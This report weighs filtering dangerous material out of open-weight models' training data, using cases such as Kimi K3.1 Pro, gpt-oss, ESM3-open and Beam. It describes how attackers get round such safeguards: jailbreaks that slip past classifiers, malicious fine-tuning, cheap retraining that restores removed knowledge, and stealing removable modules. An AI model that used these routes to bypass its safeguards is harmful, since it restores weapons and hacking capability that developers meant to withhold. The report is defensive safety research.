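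There is even less evidence for the other dangerous subjects. Chen and colleagues reported one combined score for weapons knowledge, so their result does not show how well filtering worked for chemistry alone. The main evidence for hacking is the cybersecurity module in GRAM, for which researchers measured only how well the model predicted text. O'Brien has said it may be hard to remove hacking knowledge without making a model worse at ordinary programming, and that he would like to find out.

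### Filtering as one layer among several

Even the strongest supporters of filtering don't present it as sufficient. Rathi and Radford say it should not be a model's only safeguard, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining it with other defences. A developer therefore has to judge how much filtering adds to those other defences.

Filtering a hosted model's training data can limit the damage when another safeguard fails. Classifiers sometimes miss a jailbreak, and a filtered model then has less dangerous knowledge to reveal. The attacker has to paste in documents that supply what is missing, or the model has to search for them and reason about them at length. Rathi and Radford point out that this gives a classifier much more text to examine, which makes it more likely to detect the attack.

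Filtering is still useful alongside classifiers because classifiers make mistakes, and when one misses a dangerous request, a filtered model sometimes won't know the answer. Sceptics consider filtering redundant, since a classifier good enough to stop a model from using dangerous documents should also be good enough to stop an unfiltered model from repeating what it remembers. They would be right if classifiers were perfect. The benefit of filtering still has to outweigh the loss of scientific usefulness, and Anthropic decided that its classifiers were a better use of effort for chemical and biological weapons. Classifiers are also easier to update when someone finds a new attack.

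If a developer uses filtering as one layer of defense, the classifier has to judge supplied documents on subjects the release model never learned about. This is the best argument in this evidence for keeping a safeguard model that knows more than the release model.

A filtered model's ability to use supplied documents can also be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a hosted model could give only trusted users access to a database of dual-use knowledge. The same filtered model could then serve all users, which would weaken the commercial case for training an unfiltered one.

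None of this extra checking is guaranteed once the weights are public. Filtering still makes misuse harder for people with little skill or data, and its effect persists through the ordinary retraining that removes other safeguards. The published experiments suggest that it adds some delay and expense for a competent attacker who has the right papers, but probably not much of either.

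## Who has released a filtered model and kept an unfiltered one?

Several developers have released a model trained on filtered data and kept a less filtered one. They have mostly either used the less filtered model as a baseline to measure what the filter changed or sold access to it. A brief search found no case of a developer using an unfiltered model to build classifiers or red-team data for a filtered release.

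The most informative example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in autumn 2026. It is one of the most capable open-weight models, and Moonshot filtered material about hacking out of its training data. Most published experiments on filtering used small models and removed material about biology or medicine.

### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3, the company's previous open-weight model, trained further with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

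As Moonshot scaled up the training, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws. Maier reports that the company traced this to some security material in the general mid-training data and some security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the open-weight release and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained K3, so it is unclear how Moonshot changed the mid-training data. It may have gone back to an earlier version of K3 or added a new round of mid-training. In either case the filter came late. Moonshot reports no change to K3's original pretraining, so K3.1 Pro probably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking during that stage. Late filtering removes much less knowledge than filtering from the start, as Rathi and Radford found when they filtered medical data.

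Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, with security protections switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It had three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution, meaning it had to make the target run any code the attacker chooses. Constantin (2026) gives the scores for four models in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The last column shows the whole number of tasks each score would represent if the test had 21.

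| Model | Score | Tasks out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

The released model, K3.1 Pro, improved on K3 by 48 percentage points, while the unfiltered version improved by 57. K3.1 Pro therefore achieved about five sixths of the unfiltered version's improvement without the security data.

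The most likely explanation is that exploiting software depends mainly on general coding skill. To write an exploit, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it could fail, write a program and debug it until it works. Ordinary programming tasks teach all of this, so O'Brien's worry that hacking is hard to separate from programming seems justified.

K3 probably already knew something about hacking, and better general skills may have helped K3.1 Pro use that knowledge to write exploits. Some security material may also have slipped through the filter, since security fixes can look much like ordinary bug fixes. The comparison shows that a model can become very good at writing exploits without much training aimed at that skill, but not that a model that had never read about hacking would do as well.

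The size of the filter's effect is also uncertain. All four scores are almost exactly whole numbers out of 21, so the test probably had 21 tasks or a multiple of 21, such as 42. If it had 21, the filtered model solved two fewer tasks than the unfiltered one, and a difference that small could easily be chance. The improvement over K3 is much too large to be chance. Moonshot's test is therefore good evidence that the released model is far better at hacking than its predecessor, but weak evidence that the filter made much difference.

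### Moonshot's rule for releasing weights

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot aims not to release weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company did not try to make K3.1 Pro bad at hacking. Maier adds that Moonshot says the model is still behind proprietary models that have been public for at least three months.

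Moonshot also argues that open-weight models help defenders, because more organisations can inspect and secure their own software, including neglected older systems. This is a reasonable argument for releasing a capable model, but the same skill lets attackers find flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

A modest reduction in ability can be enough to satisfy this rule. On Moonshot's test, the filter moved K3.1 Pro from just above DeepSeek V4.1-Flash to just below it. But the rule only limits a model's ability relative to other models. When the best proprietary models improve, a developer following the rule can release more dangerous weights, even if defenses haven't improved.

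The rule also doesn't account for the extra control a developer has over a hosted model. A hacking ability available through a monitored service for three months may still be new to attackers the service would have blocked.

The published accounts mention the unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro only as a comparison. This is a limited use of a second model for safety work, but Moonshot could not have estimated the filter's effect without it. The unfiltered version was probably a by-product, because Moonshot noticed the growing hacking ability during training and so would already have had a model trained on the unfiltered data. If so, the baseline took little extra work to produce.

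### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the older K3 in July 2026 using ExploitBench, which gives a model a known vulnerability and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20.

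ExploitBench also gives credit for less serious outcomes. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3's similar score of 33.3% on Moonshot's test is a coincidence, because the two tests are different.

TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* explains that the agencies tested the US models with their system-level safeguards off. The comparison therefore measured the models' abilities rather than what the public could use. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations.

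After K3.1 Pro's release, AISI tested it on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into and move through. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with a proprietary model that Anthropic released in June. The two models performed about equally well on three new ranges with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones, and neither completed the hardest range. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level. AISI also reports no refusals by K3.1 Pro.

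The result on refusals matters because a model that has lost some hacking knowledge might still refuse to use the rest. If K3.1 Pro attempts whatever it is asked, someone who downloads it is limited only by the gaps the filter left in the model's knowledge, and those gaps appear to be small.

Even with the filter, K3.1 Pro also trails the best proprietary models by about as much as other recent open-weight models have. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on offensive cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights about five months after Mythos 5 came out, and AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held. K3.1 Pro might have done better without the filter, but AISI's comparison covers only the released version. The only estimate of the filter's effect is still Moonshot's, based on what may be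 21 tasks.

A developer could fix this by giving outside testers temporary access to the unfiltered model, so they could run both models on a larger set of exploits and on the same cyber ranges. This would take less compute than most other ways of using a second model for safety, since it requires no new training.

### Two earlier releases, for images and proteins

OpenAI used a similar approach for GLIDE, a model that generates images from written descriptions (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, *GLIDE*, 2021). It kept the main model, which has 3.5 billion parameters, unreleased and released a 300-million-parameter version called GLIDE (filtered). The researchers worried that people would use the model to make deepfakes and disinformation. Before training the smaller model, they removed images of people from its data, along with some violent images and hate symbols.

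The researchers then tried to make GLIDE (filtered) produce the images they had meant to prevent. It produced no recognisable images of people. They also guided its output with scores from CLIP, a public OpenAI model that was trained on unfiltered data and rates how well an image matches a description. With this guidance, GLIDE (filtered) produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful images.

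Using CLIP with GLIDE (filtered) is an early example of outside help undoing some of a filter's effect, much as documents in a prompt do for a filtered language model. The researchers found that using CLIP with another public image model produced images of roughly the same quality, which suggested that releasing GLIDE (filtered) would add little risk. Like Moonshot, they judged the release by what was already available.

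Filtering out pictures of people for GLIDE was also easier than filtering out hacking would be. A classifier can recognise most pictures of people, and a model trained without them can still be useful for drawing landscapes and animals. Code that breaks software is harder to distinguish from code that tests it.

In 2024, the company EvolutionaryScale released ESM3-open, a protein language model with 1.4 billion parameters that can predict and design proteins. *Simulating 500 Million Years of Evolution with a Language Model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers filtered the training data to remove viral proteins and proteins similar to those on the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. They also removed related keywords so that users could not simply ask for such a protein by its function.

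Like Moonshot, EvolutionaryScale used a version trained without the filter as a baseline for its released model. Filtering made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins. The company kept its larger models, with up to 98 billion parameters, as hosted products.

ESM3-open's filter seems to have been much more selective than Moonshot's. Viral proteins are easy to find because databases record which organism a protein comes from, and a model can learn a lot about human or bacterial proteins without them. But restoring the missing knowledge would probably take few resources, as it did for Maiwald and colleagues with their own protein models.

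Evo 2's developers trained it on DNA but left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black, Hanke and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting the sequences of other viruses. It also gained some ability to identify coronavirus mutations that help the virus escape immunity, even though the new training data contained no sequences from the virus that causes COVID-19.

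This second ability was weak. The model ranked an escape mutation above another mutation about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Retraining with little compute restored basic familiarity with viruses, but this experiment doesn't show that it produced a useful tool for designing them.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered weapons material out of the pretraining data for its gpt-oss language models, which it released in August 2025. It did not publish results for an unfiltered version. Instead, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous gpt-oss could become if a well-resourced attacker trained it further.

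They called this malicious fine-tuning, and tried it in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained the model with reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating a biological threat, and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the results with OpenAI's hosted models and other developers' open-weight models.

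Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk level in both subjects. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, but it did not add substantially to what those models could already do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

For a release decision, malicious fine-tuning is probably a more useful test than a comparison with an unfiltered model. The unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro shows what the model would have been like without the filter. But an attacker who downloads a model isn't limited to the ability the filter removed, and can add tools, new data and training for a particular task. Malicious fine-tuning covers all of these. However, the result depends on the testers' skill, so a disappointing attack could mean that the model is safe or that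 someone else would have done better.

The test also could not show how much the filter contributed, because it did not include an unfiltered gpt-oss given the same malicious training. OpenAI's comparison with o4-mini was a rough substitute, and it suggested that reducing the biology data had achieved little.

The conclusion also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI judged gpt-oss against the models of mid-2025, and a later open-weight model has matched a leading proprietary model from June 2026 on AISI's cyber ranges. A developer releasing a more capable model would have to repeat the test.

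OpenAI comes closest to having all the parts of the two-tier strategy. It has released a filtered model and keeps more capable models and the Safety Reasoner in-house. But it uses the Safety Reasoner to protect its hosted products, and there is no public sign that the model's value comes from unfiltered pretraining data. The guard models it published, gpt-oss-safeguard, are based on the filtered release.

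### Beam's second model

The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, built mainly for coding, reasoning and work as an agent. Reflection removed duplicates, sexual and other "not safe for work" material, and personal information from the pretraining data. It plans to add filters for individual harms in future models. Beam's filter came earlier in training than Moonshot's but was narrower, because it did not target biology, chemistry or hacking.

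Beam's test results are consistent with this. Reflection compared it with 12 other open-weight models on several biology tests developed by specialists:

| Test | Beam's score | Expert reference score | Beam's rank out of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 48.5% | 33% | 8th |
| Advanced biology research | 37.9% | 14% | 8th |
| Virology laboratory work | 52.0% | 21.1% | Joint 3rd |
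| Human pathogens | 61.0% | 31% | 1st |

Beam ranked higher on viruses and pathogens than on biology in general. A filter that removed knowledge of dangerous biology should have had the opposite effect. The ranks exaggerate the difference, because only one percentage point separated the top five models on the pathogen test, but the results show no sign of a gap in the subjects that a weapons filter would target.

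Reflection released Beam anyway because it judged that the model would not materially add to the threats already posed by comparable open-weight models. In principle, this standard is stricter than Moonshot's, since open-weight models are usually behind the best proprietary ones. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so several developers could each add a little risk and together add a lot without any of them breaking the rule.

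For Beam, Reflection made two specialised versions of the pretrained model, one trained mainly for coding, reasoning and agent tasks and the other for safety and alignment. It then distilled both into the model it released.

The safety version's training data included harmful requests, attempts to get round refusals, and harmless requests that sound harmful. Reflection built the dataset in rounds, each time training a model, searching for prompts that made it comply with something harmful or refuse something harmless, and adding those prompts to the data. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the final set of example answers. In the reinforcement learning that followed, Reflection used five harmful tasks for each harmless one.

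This reinforcement learning made the model refuse 8.3% more harmful requests in relative terms and answer 10.5% fewer harmless ones. Combining the two versions reversed most of the drop in harmless requests answered and about half of the rise in harmful requests refused. The final version of Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones.

In an early experiment with the same data and method, increasing the safety version from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters nearly halved how often it refused harmless requests, but made it slightly worse at handling harmful ones. Larger models also made fewer false flags in the Constitutional Classifiers experiments.

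None of this required unfiltered pretraining. Both versions of Beam started from the same pretrained model, and the safety version differed because of the training Reflection gave it afterwards. Beam therefore supports a cheaper alternative to the two-tier strategy, in which the developer pretrains one model and specialises a copy of it for safety. Since Reflection had not removed any dangerous subject, Beam can't show whether such a copy would be good enough when filtering has left a gap in the model's knowledge.

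Reflection used a jury of three open-weight models, including the filtered gpt-oss-120b, to grade free-form answers in its advanced biology tests. The graders received an explanation and a list of what a correct answer should contain, both written by human experts, so they did not need to know the answers themselves. This suggests that a filtered model can do some of the grading that the two-tier strategy gives to an unfiltered one, as long as someone writes good reference material.

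Other developers have published less about their filters. In the same month that Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, Meta released a large open-weight model, which Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes as having 816 billion parameters. A brief search found no account of a filter like Moonshot's for Meta's model, though Meta may still have used one.

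### Baseline, product or source of safeguards

The unfiltered versions of K3.1 Pro and ESM3-open are known to have served as baselines. EvolutionaryScale's larger models and the OpenAI models that Wallace and colleagues compared with gpt-oss are products. OpenAI used the full GLIDE model for research. Only Reflection is known to have used a second model to make its released model safer, and both models had the same filtered pretraining.

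Companies rarely explain how they train their internal classifiers, partly because the details could help attackers, so a developer could be using an unfiltered model for this without any public record. But Moonshot and EvolutionaryScale had a reason to advertise their precautions, and both described the filter and the comparison in some detail. If they had also used their unfiltered models to produce safeguards for the release, they would probably have said so.

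| Release | What the developer filtered out, and when | What it kept | Known use of the model it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLIDE (filtered), 2021 | People, some violent images and hate symbols, before training | A larger unfiltered model | Research |
| ESM3-open, 2024 | Viral proteins, listed pathogens and toxins, in pretraining | An unfiltered version, and larger hosted models | Baseline; product |
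| gpt-oss, 2025 | Weapons material, in pretraining | More capable hosted models | Product; rough baseline |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2026 | Hacking material, in mid-training and reinforcement learning | A version without the removal | Baseline |
| Beam, 2026 | Sexual material, personal data and duplicates, in pretraining | A safety-trained version with the same pretraining | Teaching the release to refuse |

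## What does keeping a second model cost?

A safeguard model can double the cost of training or add only a few percent, depending on how much training it shares with the release model. The cheapest method is branching, in which the developer trains the filtered model first and then trains a copy of it on the harmful text. But anyone who downloads the filtered model and has the same text can train a copy the same way. The developer also has to secure the second model against theft, which could cost more than training it.

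### How much computing a second model takes

Researchers estimate the computing for a training run with a simple rule:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to compute the prediction and about four more to compute how the parameters should change.

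The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained have 6.9 billion parameters and saw 550 billion tokens, so each one took about

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (550 \times 10^{9}) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{22}$$

operations. If one of these were the release model, a safeguard model would add the following:

| Safeguard model | Extra operations | Share of the release model's training |
|---|---|---|
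| Same size, trained separately on all 550 billion tokens | 2.3 × 10²² | 100% |
| Same size, branched for the last 50 billion tokens | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 9% |
| 1 billion parameters, trained on all 550 billion tokens | 3.3 × 10²¹ | 14% |

The small model could take even less computing if it were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio researchers often use to get the best model from a fixed amount of computing. A model with a billion parameters would then need only 20 billion tokens, which would add about 0.5%.

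These figures are shares of a single training run. A developer also uses computing power for experiments, failed runs and serving customers, so a second full run adds less than 100% to its total budget. A second run is still a large expense for a leading model, and it occupies hardware that could be used to train the next model.

It is unclear whether a cheap safeguard model recognises harm as well as an expensive one. HateBERT's modest gains are encouraging for branching, but the probe results from Sam and colleagues count against it, and Anthropic's tests of larger and smaller classifiers count against using a very small model. None of these experiments compared the three options in the table.

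### Why the filtered model has to come first

Branching works only if the developer filters the base model's data from the beginning. It can then add the missing subject to a copy and release the original. If it filters only the later stages of training, the release model keeps whatever the base model has already learned, as Kimi K3.1 Pro probably did.

The timing of filtering matters. Rathi and Radford found a tenfold loss when they started filtering 40% of the way through training, and they describe filtering only towards the end as "exponentially worse" than filtering throughout.

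They infer from the same result that branching would be fairly cheap. There is some logic to this, since a model that can learn a lot of medicine in the first 40% of training might also learn a lot in an extra stage at the end. But the experiment varied only the point at which filtering started, and didn't test adding medical text to a filtered model. An extra stage as long as 40% of pretraining would also not be cheap.

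Roland and colleagues tested branching more directly by training a base model with 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of filtered text. They then trained a separate copy on each subject that had been filtered out, mixed with four times as much ordinary text. Their settings imply that each copy's extra training used about 200 million tokens, a little over 1% of the base model's training. The copies predicted text about their subjects roughly as well as models trained on those subjects from the start.

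In a smaller test on children's stories, the branched copies were slightly better than an unfiltered model on the added topic but worse on the other topics. On those other topics, the unfiltered model would have needed only 87% of its training to match the branched copies, and 96% to match separately trained models. This loss is probably acceptable in a safeguard model, which doesn't have to be a good general assistant.

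Branching may take more training than these results suggest, because each subject had only about 40 million tokens of text and the researchers measured prediction rather than harm recognition. *Beyond Data Filtering* also cites research suggesting that models learn a subject less well from later fine-tuning than from pretraining. The 9% in the table may therefore be a more realistic estimate than 1%.

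### Cheap for the developer, cheap for an attacker

A developer can make a branched safeguard model by training a copy of the release model on the harmful text, and an attacker who has downloaded the release model would undo the filter the same way. *Beyond Data Filtering* trained a model on Wikipedia without biology or related subjects, then retrained it on an equal mix of biology and other articles. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology to match the unfiltered model. Including the other articles, the retraining data was about 5% of the size of the original corpus. The developer and the attacker would both need this amount of retraining.

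Rathi and Radford think an adversary would find this expensive. That is plausible for a very large model, because most criminals could not afford a few percent of the pretraining cost, though a government could. It is much less plausible for a small model. The developer also has the advantage that its filter has already found and sorted the harmful text. But an attacker may want only one narrow part of the subject, which takes less text and less training.

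None of this matters much for a hosted model, because attackers don't have the weights. For an open-weight model, the developer should treat the cost of adding the knowledge back to its own branch as an estimate of what an attack would cost. If that turns out to be surprisingly cheap, the developer saves money on safety work but has a reason to reconsider the release.

### Getting both models from one training run

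Several methods aim to produce both models in a single run by storing the dangerous knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can remove. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) is the early work on this. During training, each example produces gradients, which indicate how to change the model's parameters. Gradient routing masks these gradients so that the developer can choose which parameters each example changes. If virology papers mostly change one region of the network, deleting that region should remove most of the model's knowledge of virology.

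The original version wasted a lot of compute. *Beyond Data Filtering* used it to remove biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia, and the resulting model was only about as good as an ordinary filtered model 20% of the way through training. The paper suggests this is because the method masks the gradients of the model's activations, which also disrupts learning in other parameters.

Their own method, selective gradient masking, masks the gradients of the parameters instead. It works as follows:

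1. Reserve a small part of every layer for the dangerous subject. In the Wikipedia model, which had 254 million parameters, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 units in the layer's other main block.
2. Sort the training text into three groups: text that is clearly about the subject, text that clearly isn't, and everything else.
3. For text about the subject, run the whole model but update only the reserved part.
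4. For text that clearly isn't about the subject, switch the reserved part off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without it.
5. Train normally on everything else.
6. At the end, set the reserved parameters to zero in the release model and keep the complete version in-house.

The method needed 5% to 6% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same level of general knowledge. The release model and the strictly filtered model both needed retraining on 92 million biology tokens to catch up with the unfiltered model. A model treated with RMU, the unlearning method described earlier, needed only 13 million.

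The method also works well when the developer fails to label some harmful text. In a test with English and Spanish stories, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The release model learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about a million tokens. This is probably because, once the reserved part has begun to specialise in Spanish, even unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes that part.

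However, the complete version, which would be the safeguard model, was poor at biology. An ordinary unfiltered model could have matched it with 15% of the training. Looser masking raised this to 70%, but the release model then kept more biology. An ordinary model would have needed 12% of its training to match that release model, compared with 5% to match a model made by filtering out only the biology articles. A developer using this method therefore has to trade biology knowledge in the safeguard model against its removal from the release model. Branching avoids this trade-off because later training on the copy can't affect the original.

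GRAM, the 2026 method with removable modules, does better on this point. With a module switched on, Roland and colleagues' models were about as good at its subject as models trained on it normally, and the whole set took no more computing than one ordinary training run. They report using a fifth of the computing that separate training would take, but that figure is for five combinations of subjects. For a developer who wants two models, GRAM at most halves the computing. Branching with small adapters matched GRAM in most of the tests with the same amount of computing.

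GRAM's advantage is in combining subjects, which matters because a safeguard model should know about viruses, hacking and nuclear physics at the same time. GRAM performed just as well with all its modules on, even though it was never trained that way, whereas switching on several separately trained adapters made the model worse. A developer using branching could avoid this decline by training a single copy on all the subjects.

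The tests of GRAM's tamper resistance were mild, since the attacker had only about half a million tokens on each subject. Roland and colleagues expect that someone with much more text or computing could partly restore even a filtered model. They also warn that GRAM would take significant engineering work and add complexity that leading developers may not want.

### Splitting a model that is already trained

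Many developers already have an unfiltered model and would rather not train another from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents REX, a method for these developers. It applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Two of the models used in the paper have 256 experts per layer and pick eight for each token.

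REX has four main steps:

1. Find the eight experts in each layer that the model uses much more for dangerous text than for ordinary text. Copy them as new experts and weaken the originals.
2. Train the model on both kinds of text. Dangerous text updates only the new experts and the router, and ordinary text updates only the old experts and the router. Extra penalties train the router to keep the two kinds of text apart.
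3. Remove the new experts and apply a light round of RMU to what is left.
4. Put the new experts back, post-train the complete model, and remove them again to get the release model.

Removing the new experts lowered one model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 80.8% to 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on MMLU, the general test, fell by only 2.9 points. Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the complete model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data. When they removed the experts afterwards, the biology score was 42.8%.

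That result is relevant to the developer's own post-training. Someone who downloads the release model has no access to the removed experts, so any fine-tuning starts from the reduced model. Jin and colleagues tested this too, and the results were much worse:

| Model | Original score | New experts removed | After RMU as well | After ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 62.9% | 32.4% | 63.0% |
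| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% | 55.7% |

For the first two models, fine-tuning returned the score almost exactly to where it was before RMU. Removing the experts seems to have erased some of the knowledge permanently, while RMU only hid the rest. The fine-tuning data contained no life-science material, so someone could restore the hidden knowledge by accident. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore biology knowledge in the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*. REX is therefore a poor replacement for filtering in an open-weight release. It resisted fine-tuning better on hacking questions, where all three models scored about 36% after the same fine-tuning, but their original scores were only 51% to 59%.

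REX is more useful for a hosted release. It needs no new pretraining, and a single round of post-training produces both models. The developer still has the original model, which could serve as the safeguard model without any of this work.

Distillation is another way to start from an unfiltered model. The developer trains a copy of that model to unlearn the dangerous subject, then trains a new model from scratch to imitate the copy's outputs. The new model has its own parameters, so it doesn't inherit the knowledge that unlearning leaves hidden in the copy. According to Rathi and Radford, Lee and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model distilled this way can match one trained only on harmless data.

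Distilling the old model into a new one of the same size, using the same number of tokens, takes a third more compute than an ordinary second training run. Training the new model takes $6ND$ operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens, and running the old model to produce the outputs takes another $2ND$. Distillation makes more sense when the release model is much smaller, especially if the developer was going to distil a small model anyway.

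### Filtering the text, and what else goes with it

A developer needs the filter for the release model even if it doesn't keep a second model, and the same filter collects the text for a branched safeguard model. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation in O'Brien and colleagues' work, but it occupied 80 Nvidia H100 processors for about a day and a half, or 2,900 processor-hours.

Filtering's share is larger when measured in machine time. If an H100 performs about 400 trillion operations per second in training, a typical speed, training one of the paper's models would take around 16,000 H100-hours. Filtering would then have taken almost a fifth as long. This is probably partly because the keyword search runs on ordinary processors and leaves the H100s idle, so a developer could save money by doing that step on cheaper machines.

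The loss of harmless knowledge is harder to avoid. Rathi and Radford's document filter flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical.

The Wikipedia experiments in *Beyond Data Filtering* give an idea of how much this matters. A weak filter removed only biology articles, while a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much computing an ordinary model would have needed to match each filtered model, compared with a full unfiltered run:

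| Filter | General knowledge | Medicine, chemistry and environment |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 110% | 93% |
| Strict | 115% | 33% |

Filtering slightly improved the models' general knowledge, because the saved computing went to training on other text. But the strict filter severely damaged their knowledge of neighbouring sciences. Selective gradient masking fell in between, at 62%, while removing more biology knowledge than either filter.

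Removing experts from a finished model does similar damage. When Jin and colleagues removed the biology experts, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in MMLU scores, though they make up only 15% of the questions. An average score over all subjects can therefore hide a serious loss for doctors and biologists. A second model for safety work doesn't help these users unless the developer lets some of them use it.

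### Post-training and testing

How much post-training a safeguard model needs depends on its job. A model used as a base for classifiers may need no assistant training, since the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku without post-training made the best classifier in Anthropic's comparison. A model that writes attacks and reference answers needs to be a helpful-only version. Neither has to be as polished as a public product, so post-training the safeguard model should cost much less than post-training the release model.

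The developer also has to test the safeguard model for dangerous abilities, even if no customer will ever use it. Without those tests, it can't judge how much harm a thief could do with the model, or how much to spend on protecting it. The developer has to repeat the tests for every new version. It can test less often by using the same safeguard model for several releases, although that model may become too weak to check much more capable models.

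### Protecting the model that knows more

A stolen safeguard model would give an attacker everything the filter was meant to keep out, and a helpful-only version would be even more useful to them. The developer has to guard against outsiders who break in and employees who copy or misuse the model. This adds a burden mainly for companies that release open weights, because companies with hosted models already have valuable weights to protect.

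How exposed the unfiltered model is also depends on where the developer runs it. Red-teaming and evaluation can take place on isolated machines with few users, but a classifier that checks live traffic has to run alongside the product, where more people and systems can reach it. The developer can keep the unfiltered model isolated by training a small classifier on its outputs, though the classifier may lack some of the unfiltered model's knowledge.

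Removable modules create a theft risk for open-weight releases. Each module in the 800-million-parameter GRAM model has 49 million parameters and would fit in a file of about 100 megabytes. Anyone with the public weights would need to steal only that file to complete the model. When Jin and colleagues put the removed experts back into their own models, with no further training, the biology score rose from 32.4% to 80.8%. A branched model that stores its extra knowledge in a small adapter carries the same risk. A separately trained safeguard model is a much larger file and harder to copy unnoticed.

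### Laws on internal models and illegal material

A model kept in-house can still be regulated. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish how they secure unreleased weights and how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks.

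The law counts the computing used to train the original model and any later fine-tuning, so a safeguard model branched from a base model would be covered if the base is. A small safeguard model trained from scratch could fall far below the threshold. The 6.9-billion-parameter example used less than a four-thousandth of the threshold amount. The paperwork is a minor expense for a company that already complies for its public models, but the security the company has to describe is likely to cost much more.

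For some material, the developer can't legally build an unfiltered model. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess images of child sexual abuse, with no general exception for training a safety classifier, and many other countries have similar laws. If the developer of an image model finds such images in its data, it has to remove them from every model's training set, including the safeguard model's. It can still detect known images without a model trained on them, by comparing digital fingerprints with lists from child-protection organisations.

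## What carries over from the unfiltered model to the filtered one?

A developer can easily reuse text classifiers, test questions and red-team training data with the release model. However, classifiers tend to make more mistakes on answers from unfamiliar models, and an attack on a filtered model may fail only because the model lacks the relevant information. Probes are harder to move, and moving one can't give the release model information that it lacks. Unwanted information may also carry over. If the developer uses the safeguard model to write training data for the release model, that data could bring back part of what the filter removed.

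### Classifiers on unfamiliar answers

A classifier that checks only prompts should work about equally well with either model, because users write the prompts. A classifier that checks answers has to judge the release model's writing, but it may have learned from a different model's answers.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested guard models on answers from several models under attack and found that both their accuracy and the reliability of their confidence scores depended on which model had written the answers. Guard models trained on answers from a varied set of models performed better than those trained on answers from one. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), a classifier trained on one Qwen model's answers to ordinary harmful requests did worse on other models' answers to the same kind of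 request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a similar decline in language models that grade answers for harm, and found smaller models' answers slightly harder to grade.

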